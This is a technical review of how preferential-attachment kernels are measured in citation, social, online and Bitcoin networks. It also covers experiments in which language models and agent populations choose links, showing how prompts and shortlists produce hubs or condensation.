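With only 99 links, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.11, so a linear kernel is still within two standard errors. A record with a hundred times as many links would cut the error to about 0.011 and settle whether the kernel is linear. The ten best-connected nodes, where the three regimes differ most, account for only nine of the 99 links.

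The calculation also treats the degrees as fixed while the links arrive. In a real network, existing nodes gain links and new nodes join, so the total weight changes from one link to the next. The main estimation methods differ in how they handle this change.

### Windows, histograms and likelihoods

In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong, Néda and Barabási recorded every node's degree at one date, then counted the links that nodes of each degree received from newcomers during a brief later period, usually a year. Few nodes have any particular high degree, so the rates at high degrees are noisy. To smooth them, they added up the rates for all degrees up to k. If the rate at degree k is A_k = k^γ, this cumulative rate grows as k^(γ+1), and its slope on logarithmic scales is γ + 1. When k doubles, the cumulative rate doubles if γ = 0, rises about 3.5 times if γ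 = 0.8 and quadruples if γ = 1.

Adding up the rates makes the curve look more certain than it is, because neighbouring points share most of their data. A longer window contains more links, but the recorded degrees go out of date.

Newman, in *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks*, updated the degrees after every paper instead. Each time a node of degree k received a link, he added N/n_k to the tally for that degree, where N was the number of nodes at that moment and n_k the number with degree k. This weighting corrects for common degrees receiving more links simply because more nodes have them. In his networks of scientific co-authors, the rate rose almost linearly with degree and then fell off, at around 150 collaborators in physics and 600 in biomedicine. Newman thought the falloff natural, since nobody can work with an unlimited number of people.

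But Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2015), in *PAFit*, showed that Newman's method itself produces a fall-off. If the network has a node of degree 500 for only a tenth of the period, nodes of that degree can gain links only during that tenth. Newman's formula still divides the number of links by the whole period, so the estimated rate is ten times too low. This error is especially likely at high degrees, which perhaps one or two scientists have at any time. The fall-off in Newman's data may therefore be weak evidence of limits on collaboration.

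Pham and colleagues' own method, PAFit, finds the kernel that makes the whole record most probable. Let m(t) be the number of new links at step t, m_k(t) the number that go to nodes of degree k, and S(t) the total weight of all nodes. The best estimate satisfies

A_k = Σ m_k(t) / Σ [m(t) n_k(t)/S(t)],

where both sums run over all the steps. The top line counts the links that nodes of degree k actually received. The bottom line is the number they would have received on average with a weight of 1 each. S(t) depends on the unknown weights, so PAFit starts from a guess, computes new weights, and repeats until they stop changing. With a single step, the formula reduces to links per node, as in the table above.

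In one simulated network, where the true kernel was not a power of k, the average squared relative error was 0.337 for Jeong and colleagues' method, 0.168 for Newman's and 0.015 for PAFit. Correcting the division in Newman's method reduced its error to 0.016, so that mistake accounted for most of the difference between his method and PAFit. PAFit's other advantage is that it doesn't assume the kernel is a power of k. Applied to 133 days of links between users of the photo site Flickr, it produced a kernel that rises with degree but clearly departs from k^γ for any γ.

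### When quality looks like popularity

None of these methods accounts for differences in quality, and the resulting error can be large. If good nodes attract three links a month and ordinary ones attract one, regardless of degree, the good nodes eventually have more links. They might make up 10% of the nodes with one link and 90% of those with ten. The one-link nodes would then gain 1.2 links a month on average, and the ten-link nodes 2.8. Counting links per node would give γ = 0.37, although the true value is 0.

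Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, extended PAFit to deal with this. They gave each node a weight of A_k multiplied by a fixed quality, and estimated A_k and the qualities together. The two can be separated because a node's quality stays the same as its degree rises, so any rise in its rate of gaining links must come from the kernel. In simulated networks with a linear kernel and unequal nodes, ignoring quality made the error in the estimated kernel about four times as large. With a more complicated kernel, it made the error ten times as large.

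Pham and colleagues then applied the method to wall posts among about 47,000 Facebook users from 2007 to 2009. When they ignored quality, the kernel looked close to a power of k. When they included it, the kernel was lower and flattened out for users with many posts, and the best-fitting γ was only about 0.43. Quality, which here might mean how interesting or responsive a user was, explained most of the differences in how many posts people went on to receive. As a check, they simulated the same network with a linear kernel, where the users' initial numbers of posts clearly separated them.

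The Facebook result comes from one network, and the paper describes its comparison of the two effects as "rather qualitative". The method also assumes that quality never changes, so if a user becomes more active and therefore attracts more posts, it may wrongly attribute the increase to the kernel. Almost all published exponents come from methods without a quality term, and the Facebook result is still a good reason to suspect that these exponents are too high wherever nodes differ much in appeal.

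### Citations, collaborators and the early internet

Jeong and colleagues measured γ in four networks. It was close to 1 for citations to physics papers and for links between the separately run networks that make up the internet, and about 0.8 for neuroscience co-authors and film actors.

In *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, Redner measured a much larger body of citations, from the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2003. He counted each paper's citations up to 1999 and then those it received in 2000. The attachment rate for a paper with k existing citations was close to k + λ, with λ between −0.28 and 0.37, and the slope of the cumulative rate was between 1.91 and 2.05.

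| Network | Measured by | Size | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics papers published in 1988 | Jeong and colleagues | 1,736 papers | 0.95 ± 0.1 |
| Physics papers, 1893–2003 | Redner | 353,268 papers | 0.91 to 1.05 |
| Internet | Jeong and colleagues | 12,409 networks | 1.05 |
| Biomedical co-authors | Newman | 1.6 million authors | 1.04 ± 0.04 |
| Physics co-authors | Newman | 58,342 authors | 0.89 |
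| Neuroscience co-authors | Jeong and colleagues | 209,293 authors | 0.79 ± 0.1 |
| Film actors | Jeong and colleagues | 392,340 actors | 0.81 ± 0.1 |
| Facebook wall posts | Pham and colleagues | 46,952 users | about 0.43 |

Only the Facebook figure accounts for differences in quality. Newman's exponents describe only the rising part of his curves, and the internet figure is based on a single year of data.

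With γ near 0.8, the actor and neuroscientist networks should have had stretched exponential degree distributions, but Jeong and colleagues found that a power law fitted better. They attribute this to links between existing members, such as two established actors who appear together for the first time. Most new links in these networks are of this kind, whereas in the basic growth process only newcomers make links. When they separated the two kinds of link for actors, newcomers attached sublinearly, with γ between 0.7 and 1, while links between existing actors followed a nearly linear kernel. The exponent for newcomers alone may therefore poorly predict the degree distribution of a network whose members keep forming links with each other.

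Citations show the opposite mismatch. The kernel is close to linear, but Redner found that a log-normal fitted the distribution of citations better than a power law. Redner's k counts only citations received, which average 8.8 per paper. For a kernel of k + λ, the rate equation then gives a tail exponent of 2 + λ/8.8, which is almost exactly 2 for any λ in his range. In Redner's log-normal fit, the local exponent is about 2.9 at 100 citations and 3.6 at 1,000. Highly cited papers are therefore much rarer than they would be if the measured kernel applied to every paper indefinitely.

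Ageing is the most obvious explanation. In the reference lists of *Physical Review* papers, the chance of a citation falls tenfold for every 13 years of the cited paper's age, at least between 2 and 20 years. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) also finds a roughly exponential fall. Part of the decline arises because fewer papers came out in earlier decades. When Redner corrected for that, the decline was slower but still there. A measurement that combines papers of all ages can miss the effect of age, since it records only the average rate for each number of citations.

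There are other explanations. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* mentions evidence that preferential attachment describes individual subfields well but not the literature as a whole. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) finds nearly linear rates in four subsets of the same physics data and attributes the log-normal shape to preferential attachment combined with the growth of the literature.

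### Forty-seven online networks

The broadest survey is by Kunegis and colleagues, who studied 47 online networks with at least 10,000 links each. They split each network's history once 75% of its links had formed, then fitted the logarithm of each node's number of later links to the logarithm of its number of earlier ones. About 70% of the networks were sublinear, including all the rating sites, social networks, message networks and tagging systems. The superlinear 30% consisted of all the interaction networks, such as people listening to songs or writing papers together, and the networks of page edits on the five Wikipedias in the sample and the French Wiktionary.

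The pattern by type of network is unlikely to be all noise, but the exponents deserve less trust, because taking logarithms of small counts distorts them. Kunegis and colleagues add 0.1 to each count of new links so that zeros have a logarithm. Suppose the kernel is exactly linear, and nodes with 10 old links gain one new link on average while nodes with 100 gain ten. If the counts vary only by chance, fitting these two groups gives an exponent of about 1.28. Nodes that gain one new link on average gain none more than a third of the time, and each zero becomes a very low logarithm that lowers the average for the smaller nodes. For nodes with 1 and 10 old links, the same linear kernel gives about 0.88. An estimate of 0.9 or 1.3 from this method is therefore compatible with γ = 1.

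How far an exponent is from 1 has to be judged against the error in measuring it. Kunegis and colleagues also stress that none of the 47 exponents was exactly 1, but that would be true of any set of measured exponents.

There are further reasons to doubt the results for the Wikipedias. Some subjects interest far more people than others, which is a difference in quality. The data also count every edit, so an editor who returns to the same page fifty times adds fifty links. Persistent interest from a few people would therefore look like a page's popularity attracting new editors.

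### Bitcoin, where links and money differ

Links in these networks stand for attention or acquaintance. Researchers can rarely measure the kernel for money, but they can with Bitcoin because anyone can download its full list of payments. In *Do the rich get richer?*, Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2013) analysed the list up to May 2013, which had about 17 million transactions and 13 million addresses. An address is much like an account number, and one person may have any number of them.

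Kondor and colleagues began with links, each running from one address to another that it has paid. For each new link, they calculated what fraction of the total weight belonged to addresses with fewer incoming links than the one that received it. If the assumed γ is right, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is too low, too many lie near 1, because well-connected addresses receive new links more often than the assumed kernel predicts. They tried six exponents from 0.7 to 1.35, and γ = 1 fitted best.

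In the same test on balances, no single exponent fitted well, though values around 0.8 came closest on average. In a separate analysis of balances that rose over a month, the gain grew roughly as the starting balance to the power 0.857, so an address with ten times as much money gained about seven times as much. This evidence suggests that the kernel for money was sublinear, unlike the linear kernel for trading partners.

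Yet 6.28% of addresses held 93.72% of the coins. A sublinear kernel could not have produced such inequality from equal starting balances, but Bitcoin addresses don't start equal, since a first payment can be of any size. Many users also move their remaining coins to a new address whenever they pay someone, so a new address can hold an old fortune. Inequality among balances is therefore a very poor guide to how holdings affect later gains.

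The estimate for balances has its own weaknesses. Payments vary hugely in size, and Kondor and colleagues treated a payment of 1,000 units as 1,000 separate events, although one decision caused them all. They also noticed signs that balances change by random percentages (random proportional growth), which a kernel for single units doesn't describe. Because the data cover addresses, they can't show how the wealth of an owner with many addresses grew.

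More recent data point towards concentration. *Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies* (2025) follows Bitcoin from 2009 to 2023 and finds that the ten richest holders' shares of wealth and incoming links both rose, while the group's membership stayed fairly stable. A sublinear kernel with equal nodes would make such shares fall. The study doesn't estimate γ, though, and the shares could have risen for other reasons. For instance, if one of the ten is an exchange that keeps coins for its customers, its balance grows with its business.

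### The dispute over power laws

Researchers also disagreed about whether the power laws that the linear kernel was supposed to explain are common. A network is "scale-free" if its degree distribution follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 data sets from many fields and found that 43% showed no direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure. Only a small number met their stronger criteria. Their classification, described in *Adversarial Attacks to Scale-Free Networks* (2020), has six grades. It rejects a power law if p is below 0.1, where p is the probability that data from a true power law would fit at least as badly as the observed data.

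Critics replied that this is too strict for real networks. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) points out that standard tests can wrongly reject a power law, for example when the degrees of linked nodes are correlated. It takes random samples of different sizes from each network and checks whether their degree distributions have the same form after rescaling, as they should if the network's limited size is the only reason it departs from a power law. Many of the networks passed. The paper also cites Voitalov and colleagues, who allowed departures at low degrees and concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare". *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) proposes a looser definition because a sample from a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free.

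The two sides mostly disagree about what should count as a power law. The looser definitions seem more useful for judging the linear kernel, because even the exact linear model fails the strict one at low degrees. The number of nodes in that model falls by a factor of four from degree 1 to 2 and by a factor of seven from degree 10 to 20, instead of by a factor of eight each time the degree doubles.

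But we would learn little about γ from either answer. The actor network had a sublinear kernel with a power-law tail, and the network of physics papers had a nearly linear kernel with a log-normal tail. If strict power laws are rare, then few networks have the unlikely combination of a linear kernel, equal nodes, no ageing and links only from newcomers. A kernel can be close to linear even if none of the other conditions holds.

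### Superlinear estimates without condensation

The evidence that any human network has a superlinear kernel is suggestive at best, and citations are the strongest candidate. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014), a review of measured kernels, reports that Golosovsky and Solomon found γ between 1.25 and 1.3, and Redner also saw hints that his rates rose slightly faster than linearly. At γ = 1.3, a paper with 1,000 citations gains new ones 20 times as fast as a paper with 100, instead of ten times. But Redner's own fits and those of Jeong and colleagues centre on 1, and none of these estimates separates the effect of the kernel from that of the papers' quality. The interaction networks and Wikipedias have the problems already described.

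Citations have not condensed onto a single paper. The most cited *Physical Review* paper, by Kohn and Sham, had received 3,227 citations from the journals by 2003, or 0.1% of the total. For the online networks, Kunegis and colleagues compared the size of the largest hub with the exponent γ. Networks with γ well above 1 tended to have relatively larger hubs, but this relationship did not hold when γ was close to 1.

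If some of these kernels are superlinear, several things could still prevent a monopoly. The networks may be too young, since a slightly superlinear kernel needs an enormous number of arrivals to produce a monopoly. Some networks also limit repeated links. A paper can cite another only once, so with 8.8 citations per paper, even a paper that every other paper cited would have only about 11% of all citations. Networks that count repeated edits or messages don't have this limit.

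Ageing probably matters more for citations. A superlinear kernel produces a monopoly only if the leader keeps its advantage long enough for it to compound, and most papers lose theirs too soon. Kohn and Sham's paper is an exception, with citations still rising after nearly 40 years. In social networks, limits on people's time may also prevent a monopoly, because someone with thousands of contacts can't answer them all. The flattening of the Facebook kernel is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

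The people and papers in a network can age or run out of capacity for new links, but an exponent γ fitted mainly to nodes of low and moderate degree would not reveal these limits. Two networks with the same measured γ of 1.3 could therefore end up very differently if the most-connected nodes in one of them neither age nor run out of capacity.

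## How language models choose whom to link to

Records of human networks show who received each link, but rarely which alternatives the chooser saw. Experiments with language models capture both, because the experimenter decides which nodes to list in the prompt and what to reveal about them, then records the model's choice. Three groups have grown networks this way, with a model choosing every new node's links. The resulting networks range from ones with a broad-tailed degree distribution to a near-perfect star, in which almost every node links to a single hub. The outcome depends at least as much on the prompt as on the model.

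### A list of names and numbers

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to choose whom newcomers to a network would link to. Each newcomer was a fresh copy of the model. Its prompt described a virtual social network and asked it to connect to exactly m people from a list. The list gave a random three-character name and the current number of connections for every existing node, in a new random order each time. The newcomer thus had the same information as in Barabási and Albert's model, but was given no formula for using it.

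De Marzo and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. They either showed or hid the nodes' degrees, and either kept each node's name fixed or shuffled the names among the nodes at every step.

| | Degrees shown | Degrees hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes keep their names | Hub and spoke: a handful of nodes get almost all the links | Broad distribution, with no relation between a node's age and its degree |
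| Names shuffled at every step | Broad tail, with more links for older nodes | Narrow distribution, as under uniform choice |

In the top right result, GPT-3.5 kept picking certain names, although links should have spread evenly because it had no information about degrees. It probably picked those names because their letter combinations were more common in its training text. Even a node that arrived late could collect many links if it had a favoured name. A fixed name therefore acts like a difference in quality, and the broad distribution could easily be mistaken for preferential attachment. The hub-and-spoke network is also weak evidence for a superlinear kernel, since name bias and popularity both contributed to it.

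GPT-3.5 presumably still favours the same names after shuffling, but they belong to different nodes each time, so choices based on names become random choices of nodes. If a third of the choices are based on names, a third of the links are spread evenly, and the measured kernel is flatter than the model's actual response to degree. Shuffling is still the better way to isolate the effect of popularity. But real agents keep their names, so the hub-and-spoke version may be closer to what agents like these would do outside an experiment.

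### What an exponent near 2 implies

De Marzo and colleagues report a power-law tail with exponent ν = 1.93 ± 0.12 for the version with shuffled names and visible degrees, and conclude that the model follows linear preferential attachment. The tail is clearly broad, but the evidence for a linear kernel is weak.

A purely linear kernel gives ν = 3 however many links each newcomer makes, which is about nine standard errors above the estimate. Kernels that become linear only at high degrees can give lower exponents, but never 2 or less. Even ν = 2.17, two standard errors above the estimate, would need a large negative shift in the kernel. If each newcomer makes one link, a node with 100 links would have to be nearly 600 times as attractive as a node with one, compared with 100 times under a purely linear kernel.

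An exponent near 2 can also come from a different process. Krapivsky and Redner (2013), in *Choice-Driven Phase Transition in Complex Networks*, let each newcomer draw two candidates with probability proportional to degree and link to the one with more links. They call this greedy choice. For large k, the degree distribution approaches

n_k ≈ 4/(k ln k)².

Over a limited range this looks like a power law whose exponent falls slowly towards 2. The solution gives an exponent of about 2.5 at 10 links and 2.3 at 100. One simulated network of 10,000 nodes had a hub with 3,399 links, about a third of the total. An exponent close to 2 can therefore indicate that a network is near condensation, even though the rest of the distribution looks much like an ordinary power law.

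De Marzo and colleagues' other evidence is the cumulative attachment rate, which should grow as k² under a linear kernel. They plotted it at three network sizes and noted that the quadratic part of the curve got longer as the network grew, but they didn't fit an exponent. At γ = 1.2, the cumulative rate would grow by a factor of 4.6 instead of 4 each time the degree doubles. That difference is hard to see by eye, particularly at high degrees, where there are few nodes. They also describe the tail inconsistently. In the text they call the line on the plot a maximum-likelihood fit in a network of 2,000 nodes, but in the caption they call it a guide for the eye and give sizes up to 2,500.

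The experimenters know every list and every answer, so they could test the claim better by estimating the kernel directly with a method such as PAFit.

### Stars, and exponents that mislead

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by growing networks of 200 nodes. The prompt described each candidate in a structured list and asked the model to select people to be friends with, giving a name and a reason. In the main version, the description gave a candidate's neighbours instead of its degree, so the model could work out who was popular but wasn't told directly. Papachristou and Yuan also varied the setting (school, work or community) and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

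Papachristou and Yuan's most useful measure is how often newcomers linked to one of the k best-connected nodes. If newcomers chose at random, the best-connected 10% of nodes would receive 10% of the links. All four models chose well-connected nodes more often than that. This tendency was weakest in GPT-3.5, and lowering that model's temperature strengthened it. Papachristou and Yuan observe that newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to link to the single best-connected node, which produces a star network.

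When the prompt gave only degrees, every model produced star-like networks at every temperature. This seems to contradict the broad tail that De Marzo and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. But if the nodes kept their names, the experiment resembles De Marzo and colleagues' hub-and-spoke version, and the two results agree. The networks were also much smaller, and picking out the highest number may be easier for a model in a list of 200 than in a list of 2,000.

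The power-law exponents that Papachristou and Yuan fitted are less informative. The researchers interpret a larger exponent as stronger hub formation when comparing newer models with GPT-3.5, but as fewer central nodes when comparing a school setting with the baseline. In a true power law, a larger exponent means fewer large hubs. But a star network doesn't follow a power law, and fitting one to it can give a very misleading exponent.

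Fitting a power law to all the degrees in a network, starting from 1, can make a highly centralised network look decentralised. A large network grown under the linear kernel gives an exponent of about 2.3. A perfect star with 200 nodes is far more centralised, but it gives an exponent of about 5, and a higher exponent normally indicates less centralisation. The star's exponent is high because 199 of its nodes have one link and the hub barely affects the fit. The rates of linking to the top k nodes don't have this problem.

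### The same models with more to go on

Papachristou and Yuan also tested the models on real networks: Facebook friendships at three American universities, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts between a company's employees. They removed one contact from each person in a sample, then asked the models to choose a new contact for that person. The candidates were the removed contact and people the person had no link to, 15 in total for the Facebook networks and five for the others. The prompt described each candidate's contacts and personal characteristics, such as graduation year or type of phone.

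To separate the influences on each choice, they assumed that a candidate's weight was

d^a × w^b × c^g,

where d is the candidate's degree, w the number of characteristics shared with the chooser, and c the number of mutual contacts. With raw degrees, a would be the kernel exponent γ. Papachristou and Yuan rescaled the variables before fitting, so their estimates are only a rough guide to it.

For the friendship and phone networks, a was between 0.18 and 0.54, depending on the model and the network. The models favored popular people, but apparently much less than in proportion to their degree, and shared characteristics usually mattered more than popularity. In the company network, a ranged from 0.42 to 1.38, and the models tended to link people of different ranks, which Papachristou and Yuan attribute to the career benefits of knowing managers.

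The estimate also depends on which other variables the analysis includes. For GPT-4 on one university's network, a was 0.50 when degree was the only variable. Adding mutual friends lowered it to −0.02, presumably because popular students have more friends in common with everyone. Adding shared characteristics as well raised it to 0.41.

A language model's kernel exponent therefore depends on the information it is given. The same kind of model can produce a star when given only connection counts but respond weakly to popularity when given other reasons to choose. It is therefore risky to apply a kernel measured with one prompt to a setting where agents have other information.

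### Choosing from a random sample

In the growing-network experiments described so far, each newcomer saw every existing node. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, showed newcomers only a random sample. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku. In the version without personal characteristics, they gave the model the short names and connection counts of 10 or 50 randomly selected members and asked it to choose exactly m of them and give no explanation.

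The networks started with four nodes, all linked to each other, and grew to 1,500. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert averaged the results over 30 runs and compared them with three artificial rules. The first always linked to the m highest-degree nodes in the sample, the second applied a linear kernel to the whole network, and the third applied a linear kernel within the sample. Gemini's networks were closest to those grown by the highest-degree rule, most clearly with samples of 50.

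The evidence for the other three models is less direct. Their networks had similar degree assortativity, which measures whether well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and similar degree distributions at 2,000 nodes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert infer that all four models followed nearly the same rule. They are probably right that all four strongly favoured high-degree nodes, but different rules can produce similar assortativity. Counting how often each model picked the highest-degree nodes in its sample would be more convincing.

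They suggest that the models may have based their choices on the only information in the prompt. Their other experiments support this explanation. When they added one characteristic, such as age, gender, religious practice or political orientation, the models often linked to similar nodes instead of the best-connected ones. Politics and religion divided the networks most sharply.

All of these models are old by late 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones. The newer models in Papachristou and Yuan's comparison favoured high-degree nodes more than GPT-3.5 did, but that trend may not continue. A more capable model might choose the node with the most connections more reliably, or it might give less weight to the number of connections, which is poor evidence of a good contact. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports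 that prominent types of agent attract still more connections when 100 agents choose collaborators, but its agents work together repeatedly instead of making a single choice on arrival.

### The ceiling set by a random shortlist

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's sample is an exposure rule, and picking the highest-degree node in it is a choice rule. Together they cannot produce condensation, however large the network grows, because the network's highest-degree node is usually not in the sample.

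Suppose the network has t nodes and a newcomer sees a random shortlist of s of them. A given node is on the shortlist with probability s/t. Even if newcomers link to it every time they see it, it gains at most s/t links per arrival on average. For s = 50, everyone can see the leader until the network has 50 nodes, so it can gain about 50 links by then. From 50 to 1,500 nodes, the sum of 50/t adds at most

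50 × ln(1,500/50) ≈ 170.

The leader therefore ends up with at most about 220 links on average, and chance typically changes this by about 11. With two links per newcomer, the network has about 3,000 links, so the leader has at most about 7% of them. With five links per newcomer, the maximum is about 3%. Samples of 10 reduce the leader's maximum to about 60 links.

The upper limit on a node's degree grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so the most-linked node's share of links tends to zero. No node can be more than s times as likely as the average node to get the next link, so the kernel must eventually flatten out, however steeply it rises at low degrees.

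If each newcomer makes one link, greedy choice from a shortlist of 50 gives the leader about 220 links in a network of 1,500 nodes, compared with about 80 under the linear kernel. At a million nodes, the leader has about 550 links under greedy choice and 2,000 under the linear kernel. The two leaders have equally many links at about 30,000 nodes, twenty times the size of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks. Their results correctly show that greedy choice produces larger hubs in small networks, but this does not hold for large ones.

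D'Souza, Krapivsky and Moore (2007), in *The power of choice in network growth*, had worked out the degree distribution for exactly this rule, with one link per newcomer. A newcomer links to a node of degree k or less only if every node on its shortlist has degree k or less. If c_k is the fraction of nodes with degree k or less, the chance of that is c_k^s. The chance that the link goes to a node of degree exactly k is therefore c_k^s − c_(k−1)^s. Each arrival adds one new node with degree 1 and may move an existing node from degree k to k + 1, so once the proportions have settled,

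c_k = 1 − [c_k^s − c_(k−1)^s].

For s = 1, this gives the halving pattern of uniform choice. For s = 2, the tail is still exponential, but the number of nodes there falls by a third, instead of a half, each time the degree rises by one. For large s, the distribution looks like a power law with exponent 1 up to a degree k of about s, then falls roughly as exp(−k/s). In simulations with s up to 32, the power-law exponent looked more like 1.5.

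With a shortlist of 50, the distribution looks like a power law up to about 50 links, and most nodes in a network of 1,500 fall within that range. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe their distributions as similar to a power law and rightly caution that confirming one would take much larger networks. If the models choose greedily, D'Souza and colleagues' result predicts that larger networks would show an exponential cutoff.

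### When popularity decides who is on the shortlist

Real choosers seldom see a random sample, because search engines, recommendations and referrals tend to show popular options more often. Malyshkin and Paquette (2014) studied such a shortlist in *The power of choice combined with preferential attachment*. Each newcomer draws s nodes with probability proportional to degree and links to the one with the highest degree.

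Suppose the leader touches a share x of the links. It has x/2 of the link ends, so each draw finds it with probability x/2. The leader gets the new link unless every draw misses it, so its chance is

1 − (1 − x/2)^s.

The leader's share of links, x, rises if its chance of getting the next link is greater than x and falls if the chance is less. With one draw, the chance is x/2, and the share falls as it does under the ordinary linear kernel. With two draws, the chance is x − x²/4, which is only slightly less than x when x is small, so the share falls very slowly. With three draws, the chance is about 3x/2 when x is small, so the share rises until the chance equals x, at about 76%. The limit is 91% with four draws and 96% with five.

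Malyshkin and Paquette proved that the leader's share converges to these values, that for two draws its degree grows as 4n/ln n, where n is the number of nodes, and that a persistent hub emerges in every case. The chance that a newcomer ever overtakes a leader with M links falls almost as fast as 2^(−M), so a node that arrives late is very unlikely to take the lead.

The table gives the approximate largest degree in a network of a million nodes, with one link per newcomer.

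| How nodes get on the shortlist | Random pick from the shortlist | Highest of 2 | Highest of 3 | Highest of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 20 | 32 | 43 | 550 |
| In proportion to degree | 2,000 | 250,000 | 764,000 | Nearly 1 million |

The figure of 250,000 is the least certain. The formula 4n/ln n gives 290,000, which is probably too high at this size, since for 10,000 nodes the formula gives 4,300, compared with 3,399 in Krapivsky and Redner's example.

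Picking at random from a shortlist drawn in proportion to degree gives the linear kernel. Choosing greedily, by picking the node with the most links, from a random shortlist gives a degree distribution with a thin tail. Neither process causes condensation, but greedy choice from a shortlist drawn in proportion to degree does when the shortlist has at least three nodes. If agents built on models like those in the experiments choose greedily, the search tool that supplies their shortlist could determine whether condensation occurs.

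Popularity doesn't need to affect the shortlist much. Krapivsky and Redner also considered candidates found by redirection from a random node to its ancestor with probability r. If a hub is linked to a fraction h of all nodes, each draw leads to it with probability of about hr. With s draws, its share settles where

h = 1 − (1 − hr)^s.

For small h, the right side is about srh, so the share can grow from a small value only if sr is greater than 1. This means r must exceed 1/2 with two candidates, but only 1/50 with 50. With two candidates and r = 2/3, the equation gives h = 3/4, and simulations with 100 million nodes gave 0.7503. With 50 candidates and r = 1/10, the newcomer finds 90% of its candidates purely at random, yet the hub eventually gets more than 99% of the links, because a greedy chooser links to the hub if it appears even once among the candidates.

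### Avoiding the leader

The choice rule can also cancel the effect of a shortlist that favors popular nodes. If newcomers draw two candidates in proportion to degree but link to the one with fewer links, hubs almost disappear. In Krapivsky and Redner's example with 10,000 nodes, the largest degree was 8, compared with 3,399 under greedy choice. Malyshkin and Paquette note that, for both kinds of shortlist, the largest degree grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the network's size.

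Computer scientists use the same idea to divide work between processors. Sending each job to the less busy of two randomly chosen processors greatly reduces the longest queue, and comparing more than two helps only a little more. The method could also spread work among AI agents if the chooser knows how busy each one is and the agents are interchangeable.

Condensation can occur even when newcomers choose a candidate ranked below the highest in degree, according to a result by Haslegrave and Jordan cited in *Condensation in preferential attachment models with location-based choice* (Haslegrave, Jordan and Yarrow, 2019). One likely reason is that these models draw each candidate independently, so the same hub can fill several places on a shortlist. If a hub already touches nearly every link, it fills at least two of ten places about 99% of the time, and is then both the highest and the second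 highest. Krapivsky and Redner's earlier, broader conclusion now looks too strong, since it held that large hubs disappear under any rule except picking the highest degree, even if newcomers pick the second highest from a long shortlist.

### Choosing on merit from a popular shortlist

A chooser can also ignore popularity and still help create a dominant node. Haslegrave and colleagues gave each node a fixed random trait, such as a position on a political scale. Each newcomer draws s candidates with weights of k + w, the shifted linear kernel. Degree affects only this draw. The newcomer then chooses among the candidates by the rank of their traits, for example by always taking the one with the highest or the middle value.

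If newcomers always take the highest value among s candidates, condensation occurs when the shift w is less than s − 2. With no shift (w = 0), this requires at least three candidates. Condensation is harder to produce if newcomers take the middle value. It then requires w below −1/2 with three candidates and below −1/8 with five. With seven, it occurs even without a shift.

The calculation for greedy choice also applies when newcomers choose the candidate with the highest value. The highest-value node so far gets the link whenever it appears on a shortlist, just as the best-connected node does under greedy choice. With three candidates and no shift, its share therefore moves towards the same 76%, even though newcomers don't compare degrees.

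Under this rule, however, a better node can eventually replace the leader. If traits are random, the nth node has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so about seven new record-holders appear as a network grows from a thousand nodes to a million. Each starts with one link and must gain more to take the lead. Haslegrave and colleagues cite a result by Freeman and Jordan that the largest hub usually has a substantial share of the links, but no node remains the largest hub forever. If newcomers choose the node with the middle value instead, a persistent hub can emerge, and its trait depends on chance.

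An agent might find three suppliers through a search tool that favours popular ones, then buy from the cheapest. A test of its choice rule would show no preference for popularity. If many agents bought this way, the cheapest supplier could still get most of the orders, while slightly more expensive ones got very few. Making the agents less sensitive to popularity wouldn't help, since they already ignore it. A search tool that listed suppliers at random would lower the cheapest supplier's share, but the agents would then often miss the best price.

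## Prominence and attention among populations of AI agents

In a population of language model agents, each choice changes what later agents see, so a slight preference for popular options can compound. Researchers have studied this process in experiments where agents chose collaborators, recommended songs or built on one another's reasoning, and on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents.

### Collaboration between two types of agent

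In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy grew networks of agents that answered questions together or debated. Each agent held only one of five snippets of evidence, so it needed the others to find the full answer. The two types of agent differed in their underlying model or in the role they were prompted to play. The abstract describes 100 agents, but the default settings start with four and add one at about half of the 100 steps, which gives about 54.

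At each step, a program paired up some agents, and one agent in each pair wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The other accepted or refused, and decided how much text, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning to grant. An agent's outgoing communication therefore measures the attention others have granted it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy divide this by the agent's incoming communication to get its influence.

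Larger models generally had more influence than smaller ones of the same family, such as GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4.1 mini. Roles also affected influence. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, "explainers" generally gained more influence than "verifiers", and "proponents" more than "opponents". Explainers and proponents typically kept this advantage even when they ran on a weaker Gemini model than their counterparts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass ceiling, because the more capable agents stay at the edge of the network.

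It is less clear that popularity itself attracted the agents. The prompts in the paper's appendix give the other agent's role, model, evidence and pitch, but not how many links it has, so an agent couldn't favour a partner for being well connected. But it could favour one for running on "gpt-4.1" rather than "gpt-4.1-mini", so the success of larger models doesn't prove that agents recognised better arguments.

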